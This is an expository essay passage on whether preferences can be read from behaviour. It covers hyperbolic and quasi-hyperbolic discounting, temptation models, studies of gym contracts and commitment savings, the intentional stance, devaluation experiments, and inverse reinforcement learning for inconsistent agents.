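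They might also mislead her. The cocaine users were wrong about what they were working for, and in experiments on "choice blindness" people explain choices they never made. When Carl sincerely says that he has never wanted anything so much, he may be describing the strength of the craving accurately, but he hasn't said whether he expects to enjoy the drug or sees anything good in taking it.

Suppose that his reports are accurate and that he also says he values staying off cocaine. We would then know his urge, his expectations, his evaluation and what he did, but people could still disagree about what he *really* wants. A friend deciding whether to walk him past the flat should pay attention to the craving, while a counsellor helping him plan his life has more reason to start from what he values. Neither can work out which to prioritise from the feeling itself, because a stronger craving would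 make the walk home harder without giving him any more reason to think that cocaine was what he wanted from his life.

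## Models of time inconsistency and temptation

Ana pays for a gym membership in January and then stays on the sofa every evening. Economists have two main ways to explain both choices without asking what she feels or thinks. One is to suppose that her ranking of the same options changes as they come closer in time. The other is to suppose that her ranking stays the same, but that an option she would rather not have can make her worse off just by being available. Economists have built formal models on both ideas and tested them on people who join gyms and open savings accounts.

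### Discounting

Most people care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. Economists describe this with a *discount function*, d(t), which is the weight a person gives to a reward *t* days away. An immediate reward has a weight of 1. To value a plan, they multiply each day's reward or cost by its weight and add up the results. Three discount functions are common:

- *Exponential*: d(t) = γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Every extra day of waiting takes off the same proportion.
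- *Hyperbolic*: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive. If k is 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the first day of waiting takes off half of a reward's value, but the second takes off only a third of what is left.
- *Quasi-hyperbolic*: the weight is 1 today and βδᵗ on any later day. A β below 1 marks down everything that isn't immediate, and beyond that the discounting is exponential. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this form in 1968, and David Laibson later made it popular.

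Paul Samuelson proposed the exponential form in 1937, a year before his axiom of revealed preference. According to Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, he chose it because it was easy to work with and stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary. He also knew that some people bought life insurance to force themselves to save (Ostapiuk, 2022, *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*), which a person who discounts exponentially has no need to do.

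People often choose in ways that don't fit the exponential form. In Ostapiuk's example, most people would rather have $105 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but nearly everyone would take $100 today over $105 tomorrow. If they keep these preferences, they will switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.9 and δ = 1 makes the same switch. Thirty days ahead, the $100 is worth 90 to her and the $105 is worth 94.5, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is worth 100 because it is immediate, while the $105 is still worth 94.5, so she takes the $100. This is *time inconsistency*, because she ranks the same dated options differently as time passes, though she has learned nothing new.

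The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting rules this out. A simple case contains most of the reasoning. Suppose someone can have *x* in *t* days or *y* a day later. She prefers *x* if

d(t) × *x* > d(t + 1) × *y*, which is the same as *x*/*y* > d(t + 1)/d(t).

As the days go by, *t* shrinks, but *x* and *y* don't change. If the ratio on the right differs between values of *t*, we can pick amounts for which *x*/*y* lies between two of those ratios, and her preference will flip at some point. To rule this out for every pair of amounts, the ratio has to be the same for every *t*. If we call it γ, then d(1) is γ, d(2) is γ², and in general d(t) is γᵗ. Conversely, an exponential discounter's weights for all future rewards grow by the same factor each day, so the order of her plans stays the same.

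The theorem is about weights that depend on how far away a reward is. A woman who cares more about having money in December than in January is consistent, whatever weights she gives the two months, if she gives them the same weights when she decides in June as when she decides in December.

### Ana's gym in numbers

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example that could describe Ana. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and having exercised is worth 30. Each step comes one period after the last, and a value *t* periods away is weighted by 1/(1 + t). Going home is worth 0.

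Before she buys, the membership is immediate, the exercise is one period away and the benefit is two periods away. The whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1.

This is better than nothing, so she buys. Now the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one period away, and the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1.

Going home is better than that, so she goes home. The same numbers account for both her buying the membership and her going home. The effort and the benefit have not changed, and she knew about both from the start. But both are now one period closer, which doubles the weight of the effort, from 1/2 to 1, and raises the weight of the benefit by only half, from 1/3 to 1/2.

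No exponential discounter could do this, because with these payoffs she would find the plan worth finishing whenever she found it worth starting. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16γ + 30γ² to her. If that is more than 0, then γ(30γ − 16) is more than 1, so 30γ − 16, which is the value of the rest of the plan once she has bought the membership, must be positive. But a quasi-hyperbolic discounter can behave as Ana does. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, the plan is worth 6 before she buys the membership, and the rest of it is worth −1 afterwards.

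### Naive and sophisticated agents

How such an agent acts depends on whether she foresees that her preferences will change. A *naive* agent assumes that she will carry out whatever plan looks best now. If Ana is naive, she buys the membership expecting to use it, but then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent predicts her later choices correctly and plans around them. If Ana is sophisticated, she sees that she would go home after buying, so she can only choose between buying and going home, worth −1, and going home without buying, worth 0. She doesn't buy. Strotz described this kind of planner as looking for "the best plan among those he will actually follow". Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* agent, who keeps to the ranking she had at the start, and so buys and exercises. If the discounting is exponential, all three behave the same way.

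A naive agent can put off a chore forever. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, someone's best plan today is to play video games now and clean his room tomorrow. The next day, his best plan is the same, and each time he sincerely believes he will clean the room the following day. A sophisticated agent in his position might clean half the room today, or promise his roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow night.

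Promises like this are *commitment devices*. In the gym example, suppose Ana can agree, when she buys the membership, to pay a friend 2 if she goes home without exercising. When the time comes, going home is worth −2 and exercising is worth −1, so she exercises and never has to pay. Looking ahead, she values the whole plan at 1, so she is glad to sign. A standard economic agent wouldn't sign, because a penalty can only remove options or make them worse. So when people accept penalties and get nothing in return, economists usually take it as a sign of sophisticated time inconsistency.

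If sophisticated Ana can't make such an agreement, she never joins a gym, and her choices are the same as those of a woman who has no interest in exercise.

### Ainslie's bargain between selves

People sometimes resist temptation without paying anyone. The psychologist George Ainslie, who brought hyperbolic discounting into the study of choice in 1975, explains this as a kind of bargain between a person's successive selves. He sets out this account most fully in his 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*. On his view, a person comes to see her present choice as a test case for similar future choices. If she gives in tonight, she has reason to expect to give in tomorrow too, so she has more at stake than this evening.

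With the same payoffs, and the membership already bought, this changes Ana's decision. Going to the gym tonight is worth −1 to her. Judged tonight, going tomorrow is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. If she has to choose between going on both evenings and going on neither, going on both is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so she goes. For an exponential discounter, grouping the evenings would change nothing, because a visit worth making tomorrow is also worth making tonight.

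But Ana would prefer a third option, staying in tonight and going tomorrow, which is worth 2. Tomorrow's Ana will feel the same about her own evening. Ainslie compares them to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, who would each gain by betraying a cooperative partner but cooperate because they expect a betrayal to end the cooperation. A lapse tonight would destroy Ana's confidence that she will go tomorrow, so she looks for a reason why tonight doesn't count, such as rain or her birthday. This helps explain why people find it easier to give up drinking altogether than to drink moderately, since a rule of no drinking leaves much less room for argument about exceptions.

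The weak point is the link between the two evenings. Tomorrow's payoffs will be the same whatever Ana does tonight, so if she knew exactly how she discounts, she could work out tomorrow's choice directly and would learn nothing from tonight's. The bargain works only if she is unsure of herself and treats her own behaviour as evidence about what she is like. Most people are like this, but it makes her neither naive nor fully sophisticated. Ainslie's personal rules also serve many of the same functions as Holton's resolutions, though Ainslie explains them by what a person expects to gain, not by a separate faculty of willpower.

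### Preferences over menus

Gul and Pesendorfer, who also wrote the defence of mindless economics, explain the demand for commitment in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) without assuming that preferences change. They study how a person chooses between menus before she chooses anything from one.

Suppose Dora decides in the morning where to have lunch. One restaurant serves only salad, and another serves salad and burgers. If nothing tempts her, she judges a menu by its best item, so if she prefers salad, the two restaurants are equally good to her because she can ignore the burgers. If she strictly prefers the restaurant that serves only salad, she has what Gul and Pesendorfer call a preference for commitment, and they infer that burgers tempt her.

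They assume that her ranking of menus is complete and transitive, that it is continuous, and that it satisfies a version of the independence axiom from the theory of choice under risk. Their fourth assumption is new. Under *Set Betweenness*, if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. They prove that a ranking satisfies all four conditions exactly when it fits the formula

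*U*(A) = max(*u* + *v*) − max *v*,

where each maximum is over the items on menu A. The function *u* gives the value of an item when it is the only thing available, and *v* measures how tempting the item is. From the menu, Dora picks whatever has the highest *u* + *v*. The gap between the highest *v* on the menu and the *v* of what she picks is the cost of self-control.

Suppose the salad has *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and the burger has *u* = 1 and *v* = 3. On the mixed menu, the salad's total is 5 and the burger's is 4, so she picks the salad. The menu is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her, because resisting the burger reduces her utility by 3. If we raise the burger's *v* to 6, its total becomes 7 and she gives in. The mixed menu is then worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as a menu with only the burger.

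| Menu | Burger with *v* = 3 | Burger with *v* = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salad only | eats salad, worth 5 | eats salad, worth 5 |
| Salad and burger | eats salad, worth 2 | eats burger, worth 1 |
| Burger only | eats burger, worth 1 | eats burger, worth 1 |

When *v* is 3, Dora eats the same lunch at both restaurants, but she would give up something worth up to 3 to avoid the second one. An observer who sees only her lunches can't tell her from a woman who has never cared for burgers, but one who also sees her choose a restaurant in the morning can.

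This also separates her from Strotz's planner. A sophisticated discounter pays to remove an option only if she expects to take it. If she knows that she will order the salad, she doesn't mind the burger being there. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) applies this difference to what people own. The discounting model predicts that people will hold either assets they can easily sell, such as money in the bank, or assets they can't, such as houses, but not both. With both, they could always spend a little more from the bank, so the house wouldn't limit their spending. In fact people who own houses usually have bank accounts. The temptation model allows for this, because any money they put into a house can't tempt them. But people have many reasons to own a house, and Gul and Pesendorfer said that they knew of no experimental evidence about self-control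 in their sense.

Gul and Pesendorfer present all this as revealed preference theory. Psychologists and doctors often say that addicts knowingly act against their own interests. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that if people's interests are whatever they choose, it isn't clear what acting against them could mean. They look for an answer in the person's other choices. Dora's choice of restaurant in the morning, before she is hungry, shows how she assesses the temptation she will face at lunch.

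Set Betweenness rules out some plausible agents. Dora might cope with either a burger or a cake on the menu, but not with both. She would then rank the combined menu below either of the smaller ones. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that temptations might add up like this, and that what tempts someone might vary from day to day, but they set these cases aside to stay close to the standard theory. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) reconsider what behaviour we should expect from someone who faces temptation but is otherwise a "standard rational agent".

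*Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference* contains a more damaging objection. The model depends on watching people choose between menus when nothing is tempting them, and there may be no such time. If the thought of a burger already appeals to Dora at breakfast, she may pick the restaurant that serves burgers. Temptation would then have removed her wish to commit herself, so she would seem to have no problem by Gul and Pesendorfer's test. The same could be true of Ben if he starts looking forward to the pub at noon.

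### Akrasia revealed by choice alone

In *Akrasia, instincts and revealed preferences*, Alvaro Sandroni tries to identify akrasia itself from choices, which is more ambitious than identifying temptation. An example simpler than his theory shows how a criterion for akratic choice could work. Dora picks salad over a burger and salad over soup, but when all three are available, she picks the burger. No single ranking fits these choices, since she chose salad over each of the others. If we assume that her judgement is stable and decides the choices between two things, and that only impulse ever overrides it, we can infer from her choices alone that picking the burger was impulsive.

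This inference depends mostly on the assumptions, however. Sen's dinner guest also changes what she takes when the host adds something to the bowl, but she is only being polite. Under the same assumptions, we would conclude that she had given in to an impulse. When a burger appears alongside a soup, Dora may just take the burger as a sign that the kitchen can cook. An economist who uses such a criterion has to decide beforehand which irregularities are lapses and which have good reasons.

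A criterion based on choices alone also cannot distinguish Ben from Tom, unless they choose differently somewhere besides the pub. Sandroni's result is compatible with this because it covers one form of akratic choice, and someone can be akratic without any observable irregularity in their choices.

### Gym contracts

Real gym members behave rather like naive Ana. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs, using billing records and a daily log of visits. At the two more expensive clubs, people could pay a monthly fee of $70 to $85, pay for a year in advance at a discount, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

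Gym members who paid the full monthly fee went an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months, at a cost of more than $17 a visit. Four out of five of them would have paid less for the same visits if they had bought passes. Over a whole membership, the average member on a monthly contract paid about $600 more than the same visits would have cost with passes. The monthly contract continued until the member cancelled it, and those who cancelled waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit, at a cost of $187.

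A sophisticated discounter might overpay on purpose, because once she has paid the monthly fee each visit is free, which removes one excuse for staying at home. But she would know how often she would go, and she wouldn't put off writing a short letter to cancel for months. In a survey of 48 people at a Californian shopping mall, those who used a health club expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, while members in the main data went 4.17 times a month. These weren't the same people, so the comparison is rough. When asked to imagine going only five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass.

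Naivety explains both the high forecasts and the late cancellations. Cancelling takes a little effort today and saves money later, so a naive member always plans to do it tomorrow. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that people who overestimate how efficiently they will organise their lives would behave the same way, even if their preferences never changed. Pressure from sales staff could explain many of the other findings, but not the forecasts. The records therefore show fairly clearly that members were wrong about their future behaviour, but not that they were time-inconsistent.

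The study also shows that inferring preferences from purchases can mislead. DellaVigna and Malmendier note that an economist who saw only the contracts, and assumed that members knew what they were doing, would have concluded that monthly members went to the gym at least twice a week.

### Locked savings and tedious work

If some people are sophisticated, they should want commitment devices even when these pay nothing extra. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered a new savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients who opened it couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or a savings total they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, yet 202 of the 710 clients (28.4 per cent) opened it.

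A year later, average savings at the bank had risen by 81 percentage points more among people offered the account than in a control group. The sums were small, about 411 pesos ($8) per person, and the average includes the many people who turned the account down. The bank's visits alone might have encouraged saving, so the researchers had staff visit a third group with the same script about setting goals but no offer of the account.

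In the survey, clients had said whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month. About a quarter of an hour later, they had chosen between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. Both choices had follow-up questions about other amounts. Of the clients, 27.5 per cent were less patient about the near choice than about the distant one, as hyperbolic discounters would be. Women who answered this way were more likely to open the account, as the theory predicts. The effect for men was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

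The answers are also noisy. Nearly 20 per cent of clients reversed in the opposite direction and were more patient about the near choice, and Ashraf and colleagues think that most of these reversals mean nothing. If so, some of the hyperbolic answers probably mean nothing either. The researchers also asked about rice and ice cream. Ice cream is a better example of temptation than money in a bank, but only the questions about money predicted who opened an account.

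Money is awkward for testing these models. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that someone who can borrow and save freely should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate, then spend when she likes. Her choices between payments would be consistent even if she were very impatient about spending. In a 2015 study, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger avoided this problem by having students divide tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. On that date, the students put off more of the work than they had planned to. They were much less inconsistent in choices about money. Students who put off more work were also more likely to want a commitment that would hold them to their earlier plan. Because people can't save or borrow effort, these choices are better evidence than choices about money that people's rankings change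 as an unpleasant task comes near.

### Commitments that people shouldn't have made

Wanting a commitment device doesn't prove that someone understands their self-control problem. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. Participants could take contracts that penalised them for going less often than a target, and many signed up and then exercised more. They could also take contracts that penalised them for going too often, and about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less.

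The two contracts could hardly serve one consistent aim, since a woman who fears that she will be lazy has no use for a penalty on exercise. The researchers conclude that confused or careless valuations and mistaken beliefs accounted for part of the demand. They found little connection between taking up a contract and being time-inconsistent, or being aware of it. Information that made people more aware of their own inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, whereas it should have raised a sophisticated agent's demand. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off on balance, and that paying people a little for each visit would have produced the same change in behaviour more efficiently.

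These results weaken the usual inference from commitment to sophistication, including for the Philippine savers. They don't overturn the savings study's finding that women with hyperbolic answers were more likely to open an account. But an observer who sees Ben hand over his bank card must now also rule out the possibility that he would have agreed to nearly anything his sister suggested.

People who really want help can also get the terms wrong. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which low-income savers chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose a lot, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too small to change their behaviour. Ana could also misjudge the penalty she needs. A penalty of 2 gets her to the gym, but with a penalty of 0.5, going home is worth −0.5 and exercising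 is still worth −1. She goes home, incurs the penalty and ends up worse off than if she had never signed.

### Is the agent in these models akratic?

At the moment of choice, a hyperbolic discounter does what she then ranks highest. In January, Ana ranks exercising above going home, but by evening she has reversed that ranking. The careful sceptic explains akrasia in this way, as a brief change of mind, and this may well be true of many gym members. It isn't true of Ana if she sits on the sofa at seven o'clock and concludes that it would be best to go to the gym, because she then has two conflicting attitudes at the same time.

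An economist could try to represent both attitudes in the quasi-hyperbolic model by treating the ranking without β as Ana's judgement and the ranking with β as the force of her wants. That would give a precise form to Mele's idea that a want can grow stronger as its object gets closer while the person's opinion of the object stays the same. This reading is consistent with the mathematics, but her choices fit just as well if she drops the January ranking every evening and takes it up again the next morning, so he would have to ask her which is right.

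Time inconsistency can also occur without better judgement. Gul and Pesendorfer cite experiments by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green in which pigeons showed a preference for commitment. A pigeon that removes a tempting option from its future has presumably not judged what would be best, all things considered. And some akrasia has nothing to do with impatience. Davidson's man gets out of bed to brush his teeth, which takes effort now for a benefit later, whereas someone who overvalued the present would have stayed in bed.

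The temptation model comes closer, because *u* and *v* rank the lunches differently at the same time. When the burger's *v* is 6, Dora eats it although the salad has the higher *u*. Yet in the model's terms she makes no mistake, since eating the burger is worth 1 and resisting it would have been worth 5 − 6 = −1. Giving in is her best choice once the burger is on the menu, though she would have been better off if it had not been there.

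Acting against *u* doesn't make Dora akratic, because *u* isn't her better judgement. A better judgement has to take everything into account, and that surely includes the strain of resisting. If Dora takes the strain into account, her verdict at lunch is the same as her choice, and she isn't akratic. If she leaves it out, *u* expresses only a partial verdict, like Jimmy's thought that one option is less healthy. An akratic agent would take account of how unpleasant it will be to resist, judge that she should resist anyway, and then not do so. The formula can't represent that judgement, because it contains only one total, and the agent always acts on it.

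The models allow for more kinds of maximising, so they fit behaviour that the older theory couldn't explain. But somebody who always maximises can't fail by her own standards in the way that Ben believes he does, though she can be unlucky or badly informed. This needn't worry economists who want to predict who will buy a locked savings account, or how a burger bar will affect the restaurant next door.

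### Which self is right

When Ana's January ranking conflicts with her evening one, people tend to favour the January one. Many economists likewise measure a time-inconsistent person's welfare by her ranking before the temptation begins. The discounting models, which describe two complete and transitive rankings, don't support this choice. Miller and Yampolskiy observe that neither ranking is irrational by economists' usual definition, and they quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a person's history as "a succession of separate selves" whose preferences may be incompatible. Two people aren't irrational just because they disagree, and perhaps the same holds for one person at two times.

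The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that the earlier self judges better because it is calmer and sees the matter whole. Ostapiuk retells his example of Captain Ahab, whose leg wound the ship's blacksmith must burn with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab begs him not to, and the crew hold him down. Afterwards he seems glad to be alive and thanks them. By then he is no longer in pain and isn't expecting any, so his gratitude doesn't prove that the crew did the right thing, though most people would say it does. Schelling concludes that he doesn't know, for himself or for anybody else, whether an hour of agony is worse than losing the rest of one's life. Ana's planning self is in a similar position on a much smaller scale, because in January she decides how much effort the gym is worth without having to make that effort yet.

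Gul and Pesendorfer think their approach avoids the problem. Dora's preferences don't change, so there are no rival selves to choose between, and her choice of restaurant shows that she is better off without the burger. They accept that if their model implies smokers should welcome a higher cigarette tax, and smokers vote against it, the model is wrong about smokers. Economists who side with the earlier self can go on recommending the tax even if smokers would never choose it. Gul and Pesendorfer's approach is an honest way to keep welfare tied to choice, but it treats choices between menus as decisive. This assumes that people see their interests more clearly when choosing a restaurant than when choosing lunch, yet a woman might avoid burger bars because she is afraid of what her colleagues will think.

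Ostapiuk proposes to settle the matter using Holton's distinction between intentions and desires. He argues that intentions come from reason and show what a person really wants, and that people who follow them are freer than people who follow their desires. For Ben and Carl, this gives the answer they would give themselves. But a difficulty Tenenbaum raised for Holton also applies here, because people can form bad intentions as firmly as good ones. The man with anorexic tendencies had resolved to eat no more desserts, and on Ostapiuk's rule that resolution would show what he really wanted even as he started eating one.

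## Goal-directed behaviour: when a system counts as having a goal

The forum commenter who distrusted the word "wanting" preferred to speak of goal-directed behaviour. If that term could replace "wanting", an observer could ask what Ben's evenings at the pub are aimed at without considering his cravings, his judgements or the conflict between his earlier and later selves. But "goal-directed" needs a definition too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it does. Psychologists who study learning use a stricter test, which an action that passes Dennett's can easily fail. They say that an action has a goal only if it would change when the goal stopped being worth having.

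### The intentional stance

Someone playing chess against a computer usually can't predict its moves from its circuits. She does much better by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will pick a good move. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he argued that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain or predict it. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he counts anything we can predict this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

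This may seem to count too many things as having goals, since we could also say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses this example of Dennett's. We would still have to explain why the stone follows a parabola, which Newton's physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns on the heating when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room warm" are about equally simple. For a program that plays the board game Go, the goal is clearly the better description, because "it wants to win" is short and the alternative is a huge list of numbers.

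The comparison with a description that mentions no goal is essential, because finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour doesn't by itself show that the system has one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that for any deterministic system, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its behaviour the only optimal one. We can always suppose the system believes that the slightest departure from what it actually does would permanently ruin its chances of achieving the goal. They doubt that such an attribution would ever help to explain a real agent, but their mathematics doesn't rank better attributions above worse ones.

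Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. A triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. The observer starts with even odds that the triangle is an agent heading for a balloon or a device that only reacts to what is in front of it, then calculates how probable its moves are under each hypothesis. The observer classified a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent, and did the same for one that took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device.

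Another triangle set off towards the magenta balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. The triangle looked more like a device if the observer assumed that an agent keeps one goal throughout, but it was almost certainly an agent if he allowed for an occasional change of goal. Ana's year resembles this path, and averaging her goals wouldn't explain it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) distinguishes combining the behaviours that suit two goals from pursuing a single compound goal. Someone who wanted a compromise between fitness and rest might have bought a ten-visit pass. Ana bought a year's membership, which suits the goal of fitness, and stays on the sofa, which suits the goal of rest.

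If we apply Dennett's view to Ben, "he wants a third drink" predicts his order every night, while "he wants to do what he thinks best" predicts the wrong order every night. Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that the intentional stance assumes the system will behave rationally. When Ben acts against his own judgement, the observer must either attribute goals to him that make the third drink rational or accept a failed prediction. A defender of Dennett can reply that Ben also winces, complains to his sister and gives her his bank card, and that "he wants to go home" predicts those things rather well. I think this is the best way to apply the stance to Ben, but it gives him two conflicting goals, so the observer still has to decide which one to cite when someone asks what he wants.

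### Rats, levers and devalued food

Psychologists can test more directly whether an action has a goal. Following work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, *Goals and Habits in the Brain* sets two conditions. The action must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the agent must desire that outcome at the moment of choice. A goal-directed action should therefore become less frequent if it stops leading to the outcome or if the agent stops desiring the outcome.

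*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Christopher Adams. Rats learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then gave them the reward together with lithium chloride, which made them sick, so they came to dislike the reward. Finally, he returned them to the lever but withheld the reward. This matters because a rat that received the reward again could simply learn that pressing now led to something nasty. Without the reward, a rat could press less only by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever brought this reward and that the reward was now disgusting.

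Rats with moderate training pressed less after the poisoning. After much longer training, animals may keep pressing for a reward they no longer want, which psychologists call a *habit*. The lever or the cage triggers the movement, and the reward is no longer part of the explanation. Before the poisoning, an observer taking the intentional stance would have predicted the behaviour of both groups of rats equally well by assuming they wanted food.

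To test the other condition, experimenters break the link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal that has learned to press for pellets starts getting them whether it presses or not. The animal then presses less, even though the pellets are as good as before.

Whether a system counts as having a goal can depend on which piece of its behaviour the experimenter tests. *Hierarchical Action Control* reports that rats trained on two sequences of actions performed a sequence less once its outcome had lost its value, but the change didn't affect the single movements in that sequence when they were tested on their own. Similarly, Ben's nod to the barman could be a habit while his evening at the pub as a whole has a goal.

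Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that people form habits in this sense. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys to earn two snacks, then eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People with one day of training then pressed the key for that snack less, but those with three days didn't. Three later studies failed to find this difference. In two of them, most people kept pressing however long they had trained, and the researchers suggested that a single day was enough to form a habit.

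Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, or had stopped eating before they were full. They repeated the experiment with money, making one of the outcomes cost participants money after the training. Among 107 students, the length of training again made no difference, but this time most responded as people with a goal should. Those who didn't were more likely not to have understood that the outcome now cost them money. In their reanalysis of the two earlier data sets, habit-like pressing depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

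To use the test to find out what someone is acting for, an experimenter must already know something about what they want. She can conclude that they are acting from habit only if she knows that the outcome has lost its value *for that person*. With people, she usually learns this by asking them.

The psychologist Agnes Moors argues in the Brains Blog discussion of weakness of will that an experimenter may devalue the wrong outcome. Someone who keeps eating when full may be eating to relieve stress, so her action has a goal even though the food has lost its value. Moors thinks most weak-willed behaviour is like this. A smoker who ignores her health may be calming herself down, or asserting her independence from people who tell her to stop. The smoker may also be right that one cigarette is more likely to please her now than refusing it is to prevent an illness later.

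Suppose Ben takes a pill that makes alcohol taste foul, and he then stops ordering the third drink. We would learn that he had been ordering it for the alcohol and not from habit. This would support the claim that he acts intentionally, which akrasia requires. But this wouldn't show that he is akratic, because Tom, who has never thought he should go home, would also stop if he took the pill.

### Inferring a reward function

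Neither Dennett nor the psychologists say how to find an agent's goal when nobody has suggested one. Researchers in machine learning treat this as a problem of statistical inference. They describe the agent's goals with a *reward function*, a numerical statement of how good each outcome or action is for it. This is much like a utility function, but it usually scores single steps, and the agent tries to get a high total. Inferring the function from behaviour goes by the name of *inverse reinforcement learning*. In its Bayesian form it has four steps:

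1. List some possible reward functions and say how likely each one is before seeing any behaviour.
2. For each of them, work out how an agent with that reward function would behave.
3. Compare these predictions with what the agent did.
4. Raise the probability of the reward functions that made its behaviour likely, and lower the probability of the others.

The second step needs an assumption about how well the agent pursues its rewards. If it never made mistakes, a single slip would rule out the correct answer. The usual assumption is *noisy rationality*, on which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

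P(*a*) is proportional to exp(β × V(*a*)).

Here V(*a*) is the value of action *a* to the agent, including the value it can expect afterwards, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always picks the action it values most.

This works well for occasional slips. Suppose an observer thinks Ben values either going home or the third drink at 1 and the other at 0. The observer considers both possibilities equally likely and sets β to 1. The formula then implies that on any night Ben picks the option he values more with probability 0.73. If he goes home on seven nights out of ten, the odds that he values going home more rise to about 55 to 1, and the observer can treat the other three nights as errors.

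But Ben has the third drink every night. Each time he does, the odds that he values having it more than going without are multiplied by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, so after ten nights they are about 22,000 to 1. If we assume he chooses less reliably, with β at 0.1, each night multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, but they still reach 22,000 to 1 after a hundred nights. Only a β of 0 avoids this conclusion, and in that case his choices are no evidence of what he values.

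The formula goes wrong by treating every mistake as an independent accident. If Ben's error has a persistent cause, such as the temptation of the bar at nine o'clock, the calculation still counts a hundred nights of the same error as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point about someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values.

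### The way to the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues modelled specific errors instead of assuming only random ones. Their agents can have false beliefs and can discount the future hyperbolically, either naively or with foresight. The observer infers the agent's rewards, beliefs, discounting and the noise in its choices together.

In their main example, Alice walks through a small town to find lunch, choosing among a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route towards the café, passes the second doughnut shop and goes in. She would have gone to the other branch, which was closer, if she had wanted a doughnut from the start, and would have kept walking if she had simply preferred the café. Unless her choices are very noisy, the model's explanation is that she is a naive discounter who values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by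 enough to resist them when they are a few steps away.

Beth has similar preferences but foresees the problem, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second doughnut shop. An observer could also explain her detour by a false belief. The detour goes past the noodle shop, and if that shop is closed, she may have been heading there because she thought it was open.

In one case, an agent ate doughnuts at two of three lunches and took a long route to the café for the other. Under a model that allows only for random errors, she prefers doughnuts and the café visit was an error. Evans and colleagues' model, which allows for time inconsistency, gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three lunches to 50 people, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café.

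The two figures are close, but the first is one model's degree of confidence and the second is the share of people who gave a particular answer. With a margin of error of 7 points, the second is also compatible with an even split. The other experiments give better evidence that people reason in this way. In one, 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, people who knew nothing about the agent's past wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model favoured the same kinds of explanation.

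This shows that the model's interpretations of behaviour roughly match people's. It doesn't show that either set is right, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a standard other than human opinion. Their model also treats the ranking without discounting as the agent's preference and the discounting as a bias. Someone who sided with the evening self would reverse these labels, and behaviour alone provably can't settle which labelling is right.

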